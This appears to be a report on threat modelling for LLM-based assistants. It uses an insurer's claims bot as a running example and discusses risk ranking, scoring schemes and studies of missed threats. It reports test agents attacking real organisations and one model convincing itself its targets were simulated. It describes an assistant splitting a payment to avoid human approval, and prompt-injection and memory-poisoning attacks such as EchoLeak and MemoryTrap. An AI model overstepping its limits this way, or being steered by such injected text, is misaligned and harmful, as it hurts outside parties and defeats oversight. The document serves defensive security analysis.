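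For the most part, these models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But the three models responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package it published ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued each time.

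Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, where the harness is the software around a model. That is fair for the runs in which the models had only false information to rely on, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 took the real company to be part of the challenge, but its account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder interpretation, though it published details that count against that interpretation.

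### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in late July during a cyber evaluation that it ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, according to Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

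Here AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to Cyber Daily, so they did not need to escape from anything. AISI staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it on 28 July, but it had been going on since 25 July.

It is less clear which case this was. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes actions against "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", but this doesn't establish whether the agents mistook their targets for part of the exercise. The count of 10 in 122 combines several models, so it isn't a failure rate for any one of them. AISI asks for "caution and nuance" in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

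The gaps differed between the three organisations. The descriptions of what was missing are inferences from the published accounts.

| Tester | Missing boundary | Missing actor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The shared installation service, which connected agents to each other and to the internet | Agents under test, working together | Removed the service from the sandboxes; tightened isolation; had software monitor agents' reasoning and page staff; began training models to stop when a task is impossible |
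| Anthropic | The line between the test network and the internet, which existed only in the prompt | A model with false information about where it was | Stopped all cyber evaluations the same day; began closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside evaluators |
| AISI | An enforced line between permitted targets and everyone else online | Agents that attack outsiders unprompted | Declared a security incident, contained it and investigated |

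By September, Anthropic had also paused training and made organisational changes, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

### The test environment needs its own threat model

All three incidents happened during safety tests. Anthropic observes that a capable agent can do damage without access to anything sensitive, even though a test network of fictional companies may look low-risk. It now thinks test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

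Testing a model safely is also harder when testers switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That figure comes from an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. If it is roughly right, a test copy without those protections can be much more dangerous than the live product and needs stronger containment.

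A threat model for a test environment uses the same four questions as any other. Its assets include outside organisations, the tester's own systems and the validity of the results. Its entry points include every service that test runs share. The model under test counts as a threat actor, even if the team does not count it as one in the live system, because the test is meant to find out what the model will do.

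The insurer's test copy sends payments to a dummy account, but nobody has changed where its emails go. A test of T5, in which data leaves through a link, could therefore send a real customer's details to a real address. To keep the test realistic, the team should keep the email tool but connect it to a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them. The team should also replace the customer records with invented ones.

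Then someone should try to send an email from the copy to an outside address and confirm that it never arrives. Anthropic and its partner both believed that their test machines were offline, and they would have found the mistake by trying to load a single web page. Telling the model that it is offline is no substitute for this check. In Anthropic's tests, that false statement made matters worse because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation.

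The insurer has far less at stake than OpenAI. The insurer's assistant has no tool for running code or browsing the web, so email is its main channel to the outside.

### T9: the assistant splits a payment

The insurer instructs the assistant to settle valid claims within five working days. Suppose a customer claims £960 for storm damage and sends everything the policy requires. The handlers are busy and still haven't approved the claim on the fifth day. The payment software rejects a request for £960. The assistant then requests two payments of £480. Both go through because the £500 limit applies to each payment, and the assistant closes the claim.

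The team had already noticed that someone could split a payment to avoid approval, but it was thinking of a dishonest claimant. Here nobody is dishonest, and the customer may well be owed the money. The harm is that a claim large enough to need a human check did not get one, and the next such claim might be false.

> T9: If no handler has approved a claim above £500, the claims assistant can split the sum into smaller payments to finish the task. The insurer then pays large claims without a human check, which harms its finances and the correctness of its claim decisions.

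To test T9, the team sends 50 ordinary claims for between £500 and £1,000 and withholds every approval, so the assistant can't finish within the rules. It splits the payment in 5 of the 50 runs, compared with none when approvals arrive on time. The team then adds a sentence to the instructions stating that a claim above £500 needs approval however the insurer pays it, and repeats the test without approvals. The assistant splits the payment in 1 of the 50 runs. The drop suggests that it had mostly misread the rule, which makes it a mistaken model. In the remaining run, it split the payment even though its instructions stated the rule.

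Supporters of either view would first have the payment software cap the total it pays on a claim without approval. They would also log rejected payment requests and alert someone when smaller requests on the same claim follow. The team had considered the cap, which works whatever the cause, but had not built it.

| Control | Deputy view | Actor view | Effect on T9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the total per claim | Yes | Yes | Prevents it |
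| Alert on smaller requests after a rejected one | Yes | Yes | Detects it |
| Remove hidden text from attachments | High priority | Useful against T1 | None, because there is no hidden text |
| Tests with tasks that cannot be finished within the rules | Little reason to run them | Yes | Reveals it |
| Monitoring for permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result | Low priority | Yes | May detect versions that nobody has thought of |
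| Letting the assistant count a handover to a handler as a finished task | Optional | Yes | Removes much of the reason for it |

The two views lead to differences mainly in testing and monitoring. A team that holds the deputy view looks for people who could mislead the assistant, so it might never test how the assistant handles an honest claim when approval is withheld. A team that holds the actor view would run that test, but it could waste time speculating about the assistant's motives, or remove useful tools from a system that has only made mistakes. It could also forget that a person, not the assistant, must be responsible for a fix, as the payments manager is for T9.

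The insurer can avoid most of this by treating the assistant as it treats human actors. It records the assistant's access as a fact and its tendency to overreach as a dated test result. The team fills in the actor field for T9 with "the assistant, no attacker", which makes no claim about the model's intent.

### What evidence would settle the matter

These incidents show that models can overreach, but the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and few safeguards. The deputy view would be much stronger if independent testers gave models solvable tasks, clear limits and the safeguards of a released product, and found that overreach almost disappeared. Overreach would then be a product of bad instructions and bad test design, which ordinary engineering can correct. If models still looked for ways around their limits under those conditions, across many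 kinds of task, the case for giving them their own profile would be strong.

Testers could separate mistakes from overreach by changing one fact at a time. They could run the same task with true and false information about whether the targets are real, and with and without a written scope. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but it has not reported a controlled comparison. It also warns against concluding from three incidents that newer models behave better.

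The origin of the behaviour matters too. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, but OpenAI's own review partly answers the first. It found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and that such attempts became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This favours the actor view, because a habit learned in training can persist when the model is used in other systems.

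A company that rents its model can't inspect how the model was trained, but it can repeat the T9 test, with the rule stated and all the live controls in place, whenever the supplier changes the model.

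## How to rank a threat that succeeds only sometimes

The insurer has nine threats on its list and can't work on all of them at once. Its tests have produced success rates, such as 14 in 200 for T1, the hidden instruction in an invoice, but a rate alone doesn't tell the team what to fix first. An attack with a 7% chance of losing £480 may cost more than one with a 0.1% chance of exposing every customer's records if fraudsters try it every day, even though it sounds less serious.

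### Two rules

Standard risk management combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. OWASP's AI Exchange does the same and describes the usual tool, a heat map with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Managers deal first with the risks that are high on both. OWASP lists seven factors in likelihood, including attackers' access, motive, numbers and risk of getting caught, and the system's susceptibility. A measured success rate covers only susceptibility, so the team also has to estimate how many people will try the attack.

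For systems used at massive scale, Microsoft's rule is to rank threats by impact alone, not by likelihood multiplied by impact. Microsoft points out that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Likelihood is used to choose the kind of response. People can handle a rare, severe failure case by case, but a frequent one needs automated controls.

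That would take billions of interactions a day. If the insurer receives 10,000 emails a month, it would see a one-in-a-million event about once in eight years. Multiplication can also account for scale if the team multiplies the harm by the expected number of events per year instead of the chance per interaction, so Microsoft's point about scale is an argument only against careless multiplication.

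Microsoft's stronger argument is that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss severe risks. Suppose one failure occurs once in a million emails and costs £1,000,000, while another occurs once in a hundred and costs £100. With 120,000 emails a year, each has an expected cost of £120,000 a year. The second is a predictable expense, but the first would cost nothing in almost nine years out of ten and could ruin a small insurer when it did occur. The one-in-a-million figure would also be a guess, because few teams run millions of tests, and if the guess is ten times too low, so is the expected cost.

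Ranking by impact alone also has a drawback, because a team can't rank a threat lower for being unlikely. If the insurer's supplier delivered a corrupted model, every decision could be wrong. That threat would rank above T7, the wrong refusal, even if the supplier had excellent safeguards and T7 was harming customers every week. Microsoft asks only for attention and a response plan for each severe threat, not for most of the budget, but the insurer's staff have limited attention too.

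### From one attempt to many

Both rules need a likelihood at some point, and the success rate of a single attempt can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The formula finds the chance that every attempt fails and subtracts it from 1. For T1, *p* was about 7% before the fix. Over 20 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.93^20, or about 23%, which leaves a 77% chance that at least one succeeds.

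After the fix, T1 succeeded in 0 of 300 runs. Using *p* = 0 would be wrong, because a rare success could easily fail to appear in 300 runs. The team should instead ask how high *p* could be without making that result very surprising. The usual threshold is 5%, which gives the equation

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 runs, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

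| Result for T1 | Rate used | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 200, before the fix | 7% (measured) | 30% | 77% |
| 0 of 300, after the fix | 1% (upper bound) | 5% | 18% |
| 0 of 100, after the change to memory | 3% (upper bound) | 14% | 46% |

The last row has a higher bound than the one above it because the team ran fewer tests on the newer version. Nothing suggests that the change to memory made T1 easier. Another 200 clean runs would bring the bound back to 1%, but reaching 0.1% would take about 3,000 in all. Beyond that point, it usually takes less work to add a control that doesn't depend on the model, such as the payment software's check for a recorded approval.

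### Attackers who learn

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. The 77% therefore applies to a claimant who picks a new wording at random each time. A real claimant can see whether the money arrived and reuse whatever worked. One of the testers' invoices succeeded in six of its ten runs. If its true rate was 60%, a claimant who found it would have a 94% chance of at least one payment in three more attempts, compared with 20% at the average rate of 7%.

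The bound after the fix is also weaker when attackers can learn. The 300 runs came from 30 invoices sent ten times each, so they are better evidence about those invoices than about any others. Even if the 30 were a random sample of the invoices a fraudster might write, the same 3/*n* rule means that up to about 10% of such invoices could still work. They were not a random sample, since 20 of them had prompted the fix. An attacker who studies the new mail reader might try a method that none of the 30 used.

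The insurer can also learn between attempts. If it sends an account's claims to a handler after two suspicious attachments, the attacker may get two attempts instead of 20. At a 7% success rate, that would cut the chance of a payment from 77% to about 14%. The team should therefore record both the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

### Scoring a path through a healthcare assistant

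A team can't measure how often an attack succeeds until it has something to test. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) offers a way to rank threats at the design stage. Its example is an assistant that uses electronic health records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. The paper's diagram shows a web application, the platform that holds the records, the language model, and outside resources such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans the tasks, calls the tools and stores intermediate results.

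The researchers had already applied STRIDE to every element and added attacks from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10. They mapped the threats onto eight security boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack route. For this study, they connected the threats into attack–defence trees, one for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to records.

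An attack–defence tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the steps towards it underneath. Some steps are preconditions, which must already have happened, such as the theft of a doctor's password. Others are the attack itself, such as sending a malicious prompt. The researchers attach each control to the step it makes harder. They link steps with OR when any one is enough, with AND when the attacker needs them all, and with "sequential AND" when the order also matters.

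They then score the steps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws, in its version 3.1. The exploitability of a step is

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors are how close the attacker must get to the system (attack vector), how complicated the attack is (attack complexity), what privileges it requires, and whether it needs a legitimate user to do something. An easier attack gets a higher score. The researchers take the values from published flaws that resemble the step, or adapt them when there is no close match.

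In this method of scoring attack trees, an OR node gets the highest exploitability score among its branches, since an attacker will choose the easiest. An AND or sequence node gets the lowest, since the hardest step limits the attacker. Impact is added only at the root, so a stolen password gets the same exploitability score whichever goal it serves.

For prompt injection aimed at medical decisions, the attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The tree shows five ways to do this. The easiest, taking over a user's computer, scores 3.89, as does the injection. Adding an impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10. The researchers then recalculate the score with different sets of controls, each of which has a cost level from 1 to 4 based on engineering, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users.

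| Controls | Preconditions | Injection | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Tie sessions to a known device | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

In the third row, the injection score falls even though no control acts on the injection. It falls because the researchers treat the next step as complicated whenever most of the preconditions are complicated to achieve.

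Human approval does not improve the score once the preconditions have been hardened, because the lowest number already determines it. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they would still consider human approval for high-impact clinical actions. The best place for a control also depends on the path. For attacks on the orchestrator, controls on the attack itself gave the same score of 5.3 as hardening every precondition, at a cost level of 2–4 instead of 3–4.

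The main precondition for T1 is getting text into a prompt. The inbox has to stay open to strangers, so only controls on the later steps would lower the score.

The method is better at comparing controls than at ranking threats. The researchers scored 15 attack branches, and 13 came out at 7.5. They explain that most of the attacks are possible over a network without special access, and that each goal has one kind of high impact. All three goals therefore have the same impact score, so unsafe medical advice is rated no worse than an outage. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and advise readers to look at how far a control lowers the score. For a broader ranking, they refer to their companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, which multiplies likelihood by impact and accounts for the specialist knowledge an attack requires.

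Exploitability is also not a probability. A filter that makes an attack "complicated" lowers the score by the same amount whether it stops half of all attempts or nearly all of them, so the change from 14 in 200 to 0 in 300 would have no particular effect on the score. Logging and alerts leave the score unchanged because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once. The researchers agree that these measures reduce overall risk, and the insurer depends on them to limit repeated attempts.

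### Severity in context

The same attack can be trivial in one system and serious in another. Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, selected from 2,217 search results. They gave each threat a severity level and identified the scenarios it applies to, such as chatbots, retrieval systems and agents. They also considered design choices such as where a prompt's text comes from and which resources the model can reach. If the insurer's assistant only drafted replies for a handler, the hidden text in T1 could at worst produce a bad draft instead of a payment.

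OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) turns this kind of context into a number. When OWASP first unveiled it, SANS, a security training organisation, described it as a version of CVSS modified to account for agents' nondeterminism. This report uses version 0.8, which *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates to 19 March 2026.

An assessor starts with a CVSS score for the technical flaw and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

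uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, nondeterminism, opacity, memory, changes of identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

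In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the owner should restrict the agent's capabilities, because patching the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

Suppose the insurer's team gives T1 a CVSS score of 5.0 and a factor sum of 5.5. With a demonstrated exploit, the uplift is 5 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.7, which brings the AIVSS score to 7.7 (High). Validated controls multiply that score by 0.67, lowering it to 5.1 (Medium).

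This calculation does not use the team's 7%. Nondeterminism accounts for at most one of the ten factors, and the retest matters only as evidence that the controls work. The floor of 0.67 also suits controls that rely on a model's behaviour better than those that remove its ability to act. For example, T2, the forged approval, would keep two-thirds of its score even though the claims database now refuses every approval from the assistant. OWASP justifies the floor by saying that no control can eliminate the risk that agents add, but calls the value provisional.

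OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the difference between 5 and 6 is not the same amount of risk as the difference between 9 and 10. A team therefore shouldn't average scores, and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. Even the bands do little to separate OWASP's ten examples, of which seven are Critical and three are High. AIVSS also requires CVSS 4.0 scores, so the insurer couldn't start from scores calculated by Nagaraja and Bahsi's method.

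### T1, T5 and T7 under both rules

The insurer can compare the two rules by putting rough monthly figures on three of its threats. For T5, the theft of data through a link, the team assumes one leak would cost £100,000, because the assistant can still look up any customer's record and a reply could contain many people's details. Nobody has tested T5, so its success rate is a guess. For T7, the team reuses its earlier assumption about wrong refusals and adds an average claim of £300. For T1, the team uses the rate from before the fix.

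| Threat | Cases per month | Rate | Cost of each | Expected monthly cost | Rank by likelihood × impact | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden instruction | 50 attempts | 7% | £480 | £1,680 | 3 | 3 |
| T5: data leaving through a link | 1 attempt | 5% (guess) | £100,000 | £5,000 | 2 | 1 |
| T7: wrong refusal | 2,000 refusals | 3% | £300 | £18,000 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking by impact instead of by multiplication swaps T5 and T7. T7 came first under multiplication because it harms about 60 people every month, but T5 has the greater impact because a single leak can affect many customers and nobody can recall the data. T7 still ranks above T1 on impact, even though each case involves less money, because the loss falls on an honest customer who may never find out.

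The ranking from multiplication depends heavily on the guess about T5's success rate. If the true rate were above 18%, T5 would have a higher expected loss than T7, and both rules would put it first. The team could check this with a few dozen test runs, which would be more useful than a long debate about which rule to use.

T1's rank depends on the attacker. Suppose that, before the fix, the fraud ring had found the invoice that worked six times out of ten and used it on 100 policies a month. The insurer would have paid out £28,800 and collected £6,000 in premiums, a net loss of £22,800. T1 would then have come first under multiplication. Under the impact rule, T1 stays at the bottom if the team counts a single payment of £480 as one event, but moves up if it counts a campaign of 100 claims as one. The team should define an event before rating anything, or people will choose the definition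 that gives the ranking they want.

### Choosing a rule for each decision

The team should use impact to decide which threats it must examine before launch and which it can't dismiss as unlikely. This applies especially to untested threats such as T5, whose likelihood the team can only guess. Impact is also a suitable basis for deciding whether to build a feature at all, because a company can't undo a catastrophic leak, even an improbable one.

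Likelihood times impact is better for dividing a budget among threats that the team has measured and could survive. It lets the insurer compare the cost of a control with the losses the control would prevent, and keeps staff from being moved off a problem that harms customers every month to work on a remote possibility.

Microsoft uses likelihood to choose the response, which works with either ranking. T7 is frequent, so the insurer needs software that always fetches the whole contract. A leak under T5 would be rare, so an alert that brings in an employee at once is practical, as long as ordinary software also strips outside links from replies. OWASP advises teams to start with the highest risks but prefer cheap, quick controls. Stripping links is cheap and quick, so the insurer could reasonably do it first even if T7 has the higher expected cost.

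Researchers would need to compare rankings with later losses to settle the dispute. A company could record each threat's rank under both rules, then track attempts, successes and costs. The insurer would learn a lot about T7 within a year, but not about T5, because at one attempt a month and a 5% success rate, it would have a 54% chance of seeing no leak in a year even if its estimate was right.

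Records of rare threats would have to come from many companies and include failed attempts. The evidence would favour Microsoft's rule if threats ranked high on impact but low on likelihood caused a large share of total losses. It would favour multiplying impact by likelihood if most losses came from frequent, moderate failures that teams had put off while preparing for disasters.

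## How complete threat lists are

A team can rank only the threats that someone has thought of. T8, the instruction saved to the assistant's memory, was missing from the insurer's list until an ordinary claim happened to expose it, and T9, the split payment, came even later. Practitioners disagree about whether a team could list all such threats before a system runs.

### Endless behaviours, finite permissions

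OWASP argues that a threat list for an agent can't be complete, because an agent with many tools can chain them in so many ways that designers can't fully specify its limits and side effects in advance. Even if the claims assistant could only search policies, look up a record, send an email or make a payment, there would be 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences of ten actions. Each sequence would also vary with what the emails said and where the money went. T9 required only three payment requests, each of a kind that the insurer had planned for.

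OWASP still wants teams to model threats, but says they also need limits that apply while the system runs, such as monitoring, human oversight and minimal privileges. An agent should have no access to a tool until someone grants it. OWASP adds that companies will need special arrangements wherever a regulation assumes they can describe every workflow before release.

The reply is that a team can list the assistant's entry points, tools and permissions, which are finite, instead of its behaviours. The insurer's map has eight entry points, and someone can check each one. A cap on the total paid per claim stops a split into two payments or twenty, so nobody has to list the ways to split a sum. OWASP relies on the same idea when it tells testers to begin by listing every agent, tool, data source, trust boundary and outside input.

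This reply is sound, but a finite list can still be wrong. The reply depends on a team being able to count what its agents can reach, and in the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both mistaken about that. A single permission can also cover both good and bad uses. For example, the assistant needs the same permission to send a correct refusal as to send the wrong one in T7.

Part of the disagreement is about the level of detail. T1 covers every possible wording of a hidden instruction, which means an unlimited number of attacks. A team can hope to complete a list of entries like T1, but not a list of individual attacks. Published counts differ for the same reason. OWASP's agentic guide has 17 threats, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses a list of 193, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies 284 attacks in 98 sources. Because there is no single correct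 count, a team that calls its list complete has to say at what level of detail.

### How many threats people miss

The clearest figures come from ordinary software. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports how 57 final-year master's students in computer science applied STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. They worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation and a set of threat trees, which are checklists of typical attacks for each STRIDE category. The students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft.

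The researchers decided which threats in the trees applied to the system and compared each team's report with that list. They calculated two measures:

precision = correct threats ÷ all threats the team reported

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. On average, 81% of the threats they reported were correct (precision), but they found only 36% of the threats they should have found (recall).

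| Team | Correct | Overlooked | Incorrect | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 0.36 |
| Most complete | 53 | 2 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Least complete | 8 | 52 | 7 | 0.13 |

Seven of the ten teams had below-average recall. Without the team that had the highest recall and also reported the most incorrect threats, the average would have been 0.29.

Teams spent about 25 hours each on average, but those that spent longer did not reliably find more threats. The researchers also looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting and saw none, so adding one reminder to the checklist would have done little. They thought the students were overwhelmed by the number of threats to consider, especially under information disclosure and denial of service.

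The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the task as harder tended to find more threats, so a team that finishes its list easily has some reason to suspect the list is incomplete.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. This supports the earlier result, but there were only four teams, and only one expert checked the reports.

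Professionals may do better than students. But a recall of 0.36 may also be too high, because the researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the threat trees. Missing a real threat that the trees lacked did not lower a team's recall. The trees were written for ordinary software, and nobody had expected them to include anything like T8.

Nobody seems to have published matching figures for practitioners who model generative AI systems, and STRIDE-AI's chatbot test did not count missed threats. *RiskLens* (2026) comes closer, with a study of 21 people who had hands-on AI experience, 12 of whom had worked with AI or related technology for three to five years. Each person drew a map of one AI product's risks unaided while thinking aloud, then reviewed past incidents that a tool had selected for that product. This design can show what past incidents add to a person's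 own list, but measuring precision and recall would also require an agreed list of the product's real risks, which is much harder to obtain.

### Automated threat lists

Automation seems an obvious way to improve low recall, because a tool doesn't tire after dozens of questions. *ASTRIDE*, a December 2025 paper that extended STRIDE with a category for attacks on agents, also describes a platform that automates the whole threat-modelling process. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and list threats with countermeasures. A separate reasoning model then compares the three lists and writes a final one.

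*ASTRIDE* claims that the platform is accurate, but its evaluation can't support that. The researchers trained the image models on about 1,200 diagrams and threat labels, all of which they generated automatically. They report that error was consistently higher on diagrams kept back from training than on the training diagrams, in places up to three times as high. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely to handle new ones well. In the sample outputs they show, one model flagged only prompt injection in a system before training, but also flagged poisoned context and unsafe use of tools afterwards.

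The samples suggest that training made the models name more kinds of attack. But the researchers don't report precision or recall, and they didn't compare the final lists with lists by experts. Scores on their own test diagrams wouldn't have shown how complete the lists were either, because the labels were generated automatically. A high score would mean only that the models' answers matched the generator's.

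Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided this problem by using two applications that other developers had made insecure on purpose. Because the faults were known, the researchers didn't have to guess what a good list would contain. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed STRIDE rules. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of faults. An expert counted a fault as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

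| Test | Known faults | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application, from the data flow diagram alone | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, two sets of results with extra documentation combined | 63 | 58 | 35 |
| AI faults within VulnBank, best results | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row fits the earlier comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in which a method using only STRIDE missed prompt injection. ThreMoLIA draws on AI catalogues from MITRE and OWASP, so part of its advantage comes from better questions rather than the language model.

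The test measures only recall. Adamov and colleagues chose not to count threats without a matching fault as mistakes, because there is no limit to how many valid threats a team could list. This is reasonable for threat modelling, but it makes the scoring lenient, since a tool could score well by listing a thousand threats that someone would then have to review. GPT-5's training data may also have included both applications. The researchers changed the names to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognise the designs. They also developed one of the two tools they compared.

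In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) used six tools to produce 56 threat models of two systems with biometric login, then compared these with four reference lists based on the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to people's, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at identifying the threats that experts had found. How the researchers prompted a tool mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of its model.

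People produced the reference lists in this study, but a language model matched the threats by converting each description into numbers that represent its meaning and comparing them. The model might wrongly match T1 and T2 because both end in a payment of up to £500 that is not due, although one needs a hidden instruction and the other a forged email. It might also fail to match two descriptions of T3 if one team wrote "repudiation" and the other wrote "we can't tell who caused this".

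The two studies are compatible because they test for different kinds of threat. A known fault in a public training application is usually of a familiar type, which a tool with several catalogues should be good at finding, while an expert's list is more likely to depend on how a particular organisation works. Even for familiar types, a larger model isn't always enough. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling, and extra training on telecoms or security did not reliably help.

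The insurer could use a tool to check its list for omissions. A tool might have prompted the team to add T8 before the first test. It would have been much less likely to produce T2, because the diagrams in the design documents did not show that claims handlers approve payments by email. The team should write its own list before reading the tool's, or it may let the tool's list determine which threats it considers important.

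### Two real attacks

Another way to check a list is to ask whether a team using each starting point would have written down a real attack before it happened. Two attacks on widely used assistants make good tests because researchers reported them privately and the suppliers confirmed or fixed them.

The first attack, EchoLeak, exploits a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an email. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's official description, that an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network.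 The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In its entry in the public register of software flaws, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classes it as an injection weakness in a hosted service.

Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of a familiar attack, almost identical to T5, in which private data leaves in a link's URL. In Willison's description, the data leaves when someone clicks the link, whereas Aim Labs called EchoLeak "zero-click" because it did not depend on any specific user action. If Aim Labs is right, training employees not to click on strange links would not have been an adequate control.

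The other attack is MemoryTrap, which Cisco disclosed in 2026. It affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers explains that a routine piece of a developer's work could plant instructions that stayed in the assistant's memory. Cisco showed that in later conversations the assistant recommended insecure ways of storing secrets such as passwords, presented them as good practice, gave no warning and offered to set up the files itself.

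Claude Code used to place users' saved memories in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model is supposed to trust most. Anthropic removed them in version 2.1.50, and Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the researcher advises security managers to treat memory as a lasting way to control an agent, because an attacker who changes it changes what the model will later accept as legitimate.

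| Starting point | EchoLeak | MemoryTrap |
|---|---|---|
| System diagram | Likely, if it showed outside email entering the prompt and links leaving in the answer | Likely, if it showed which part of the prompt the memories entered |
| Catalogues | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker | Likely, because anyone can send an email | Only if the team considered people whose material developers use |
| Harm | The leak, but not the route | Insecure advice, but not its cause |
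| Tests | Only if testers sent email and watched where data went | Only if testers checked later conversations |

Catalogues do best in both columns. Willison had already seen attacks like EchoLeak in a dozen products. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, has an entry on memory and context poisoning that matches MemoryTrap. But the researcher who explains MemoryTrap on OWASP's site also co-leads that entry, so the match is not independent evidence that catalogues predict attacks.

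The table is also easier to fill in with hindsight, because anyone who knows how an attack worked can find an entry that fits it. A fairer evaluation would give teams the original design without the outcome and record which threats they listed. The insurer's team had a diagram and catalogues that marked memory as a weak spot, yet it added T8 only after a test.

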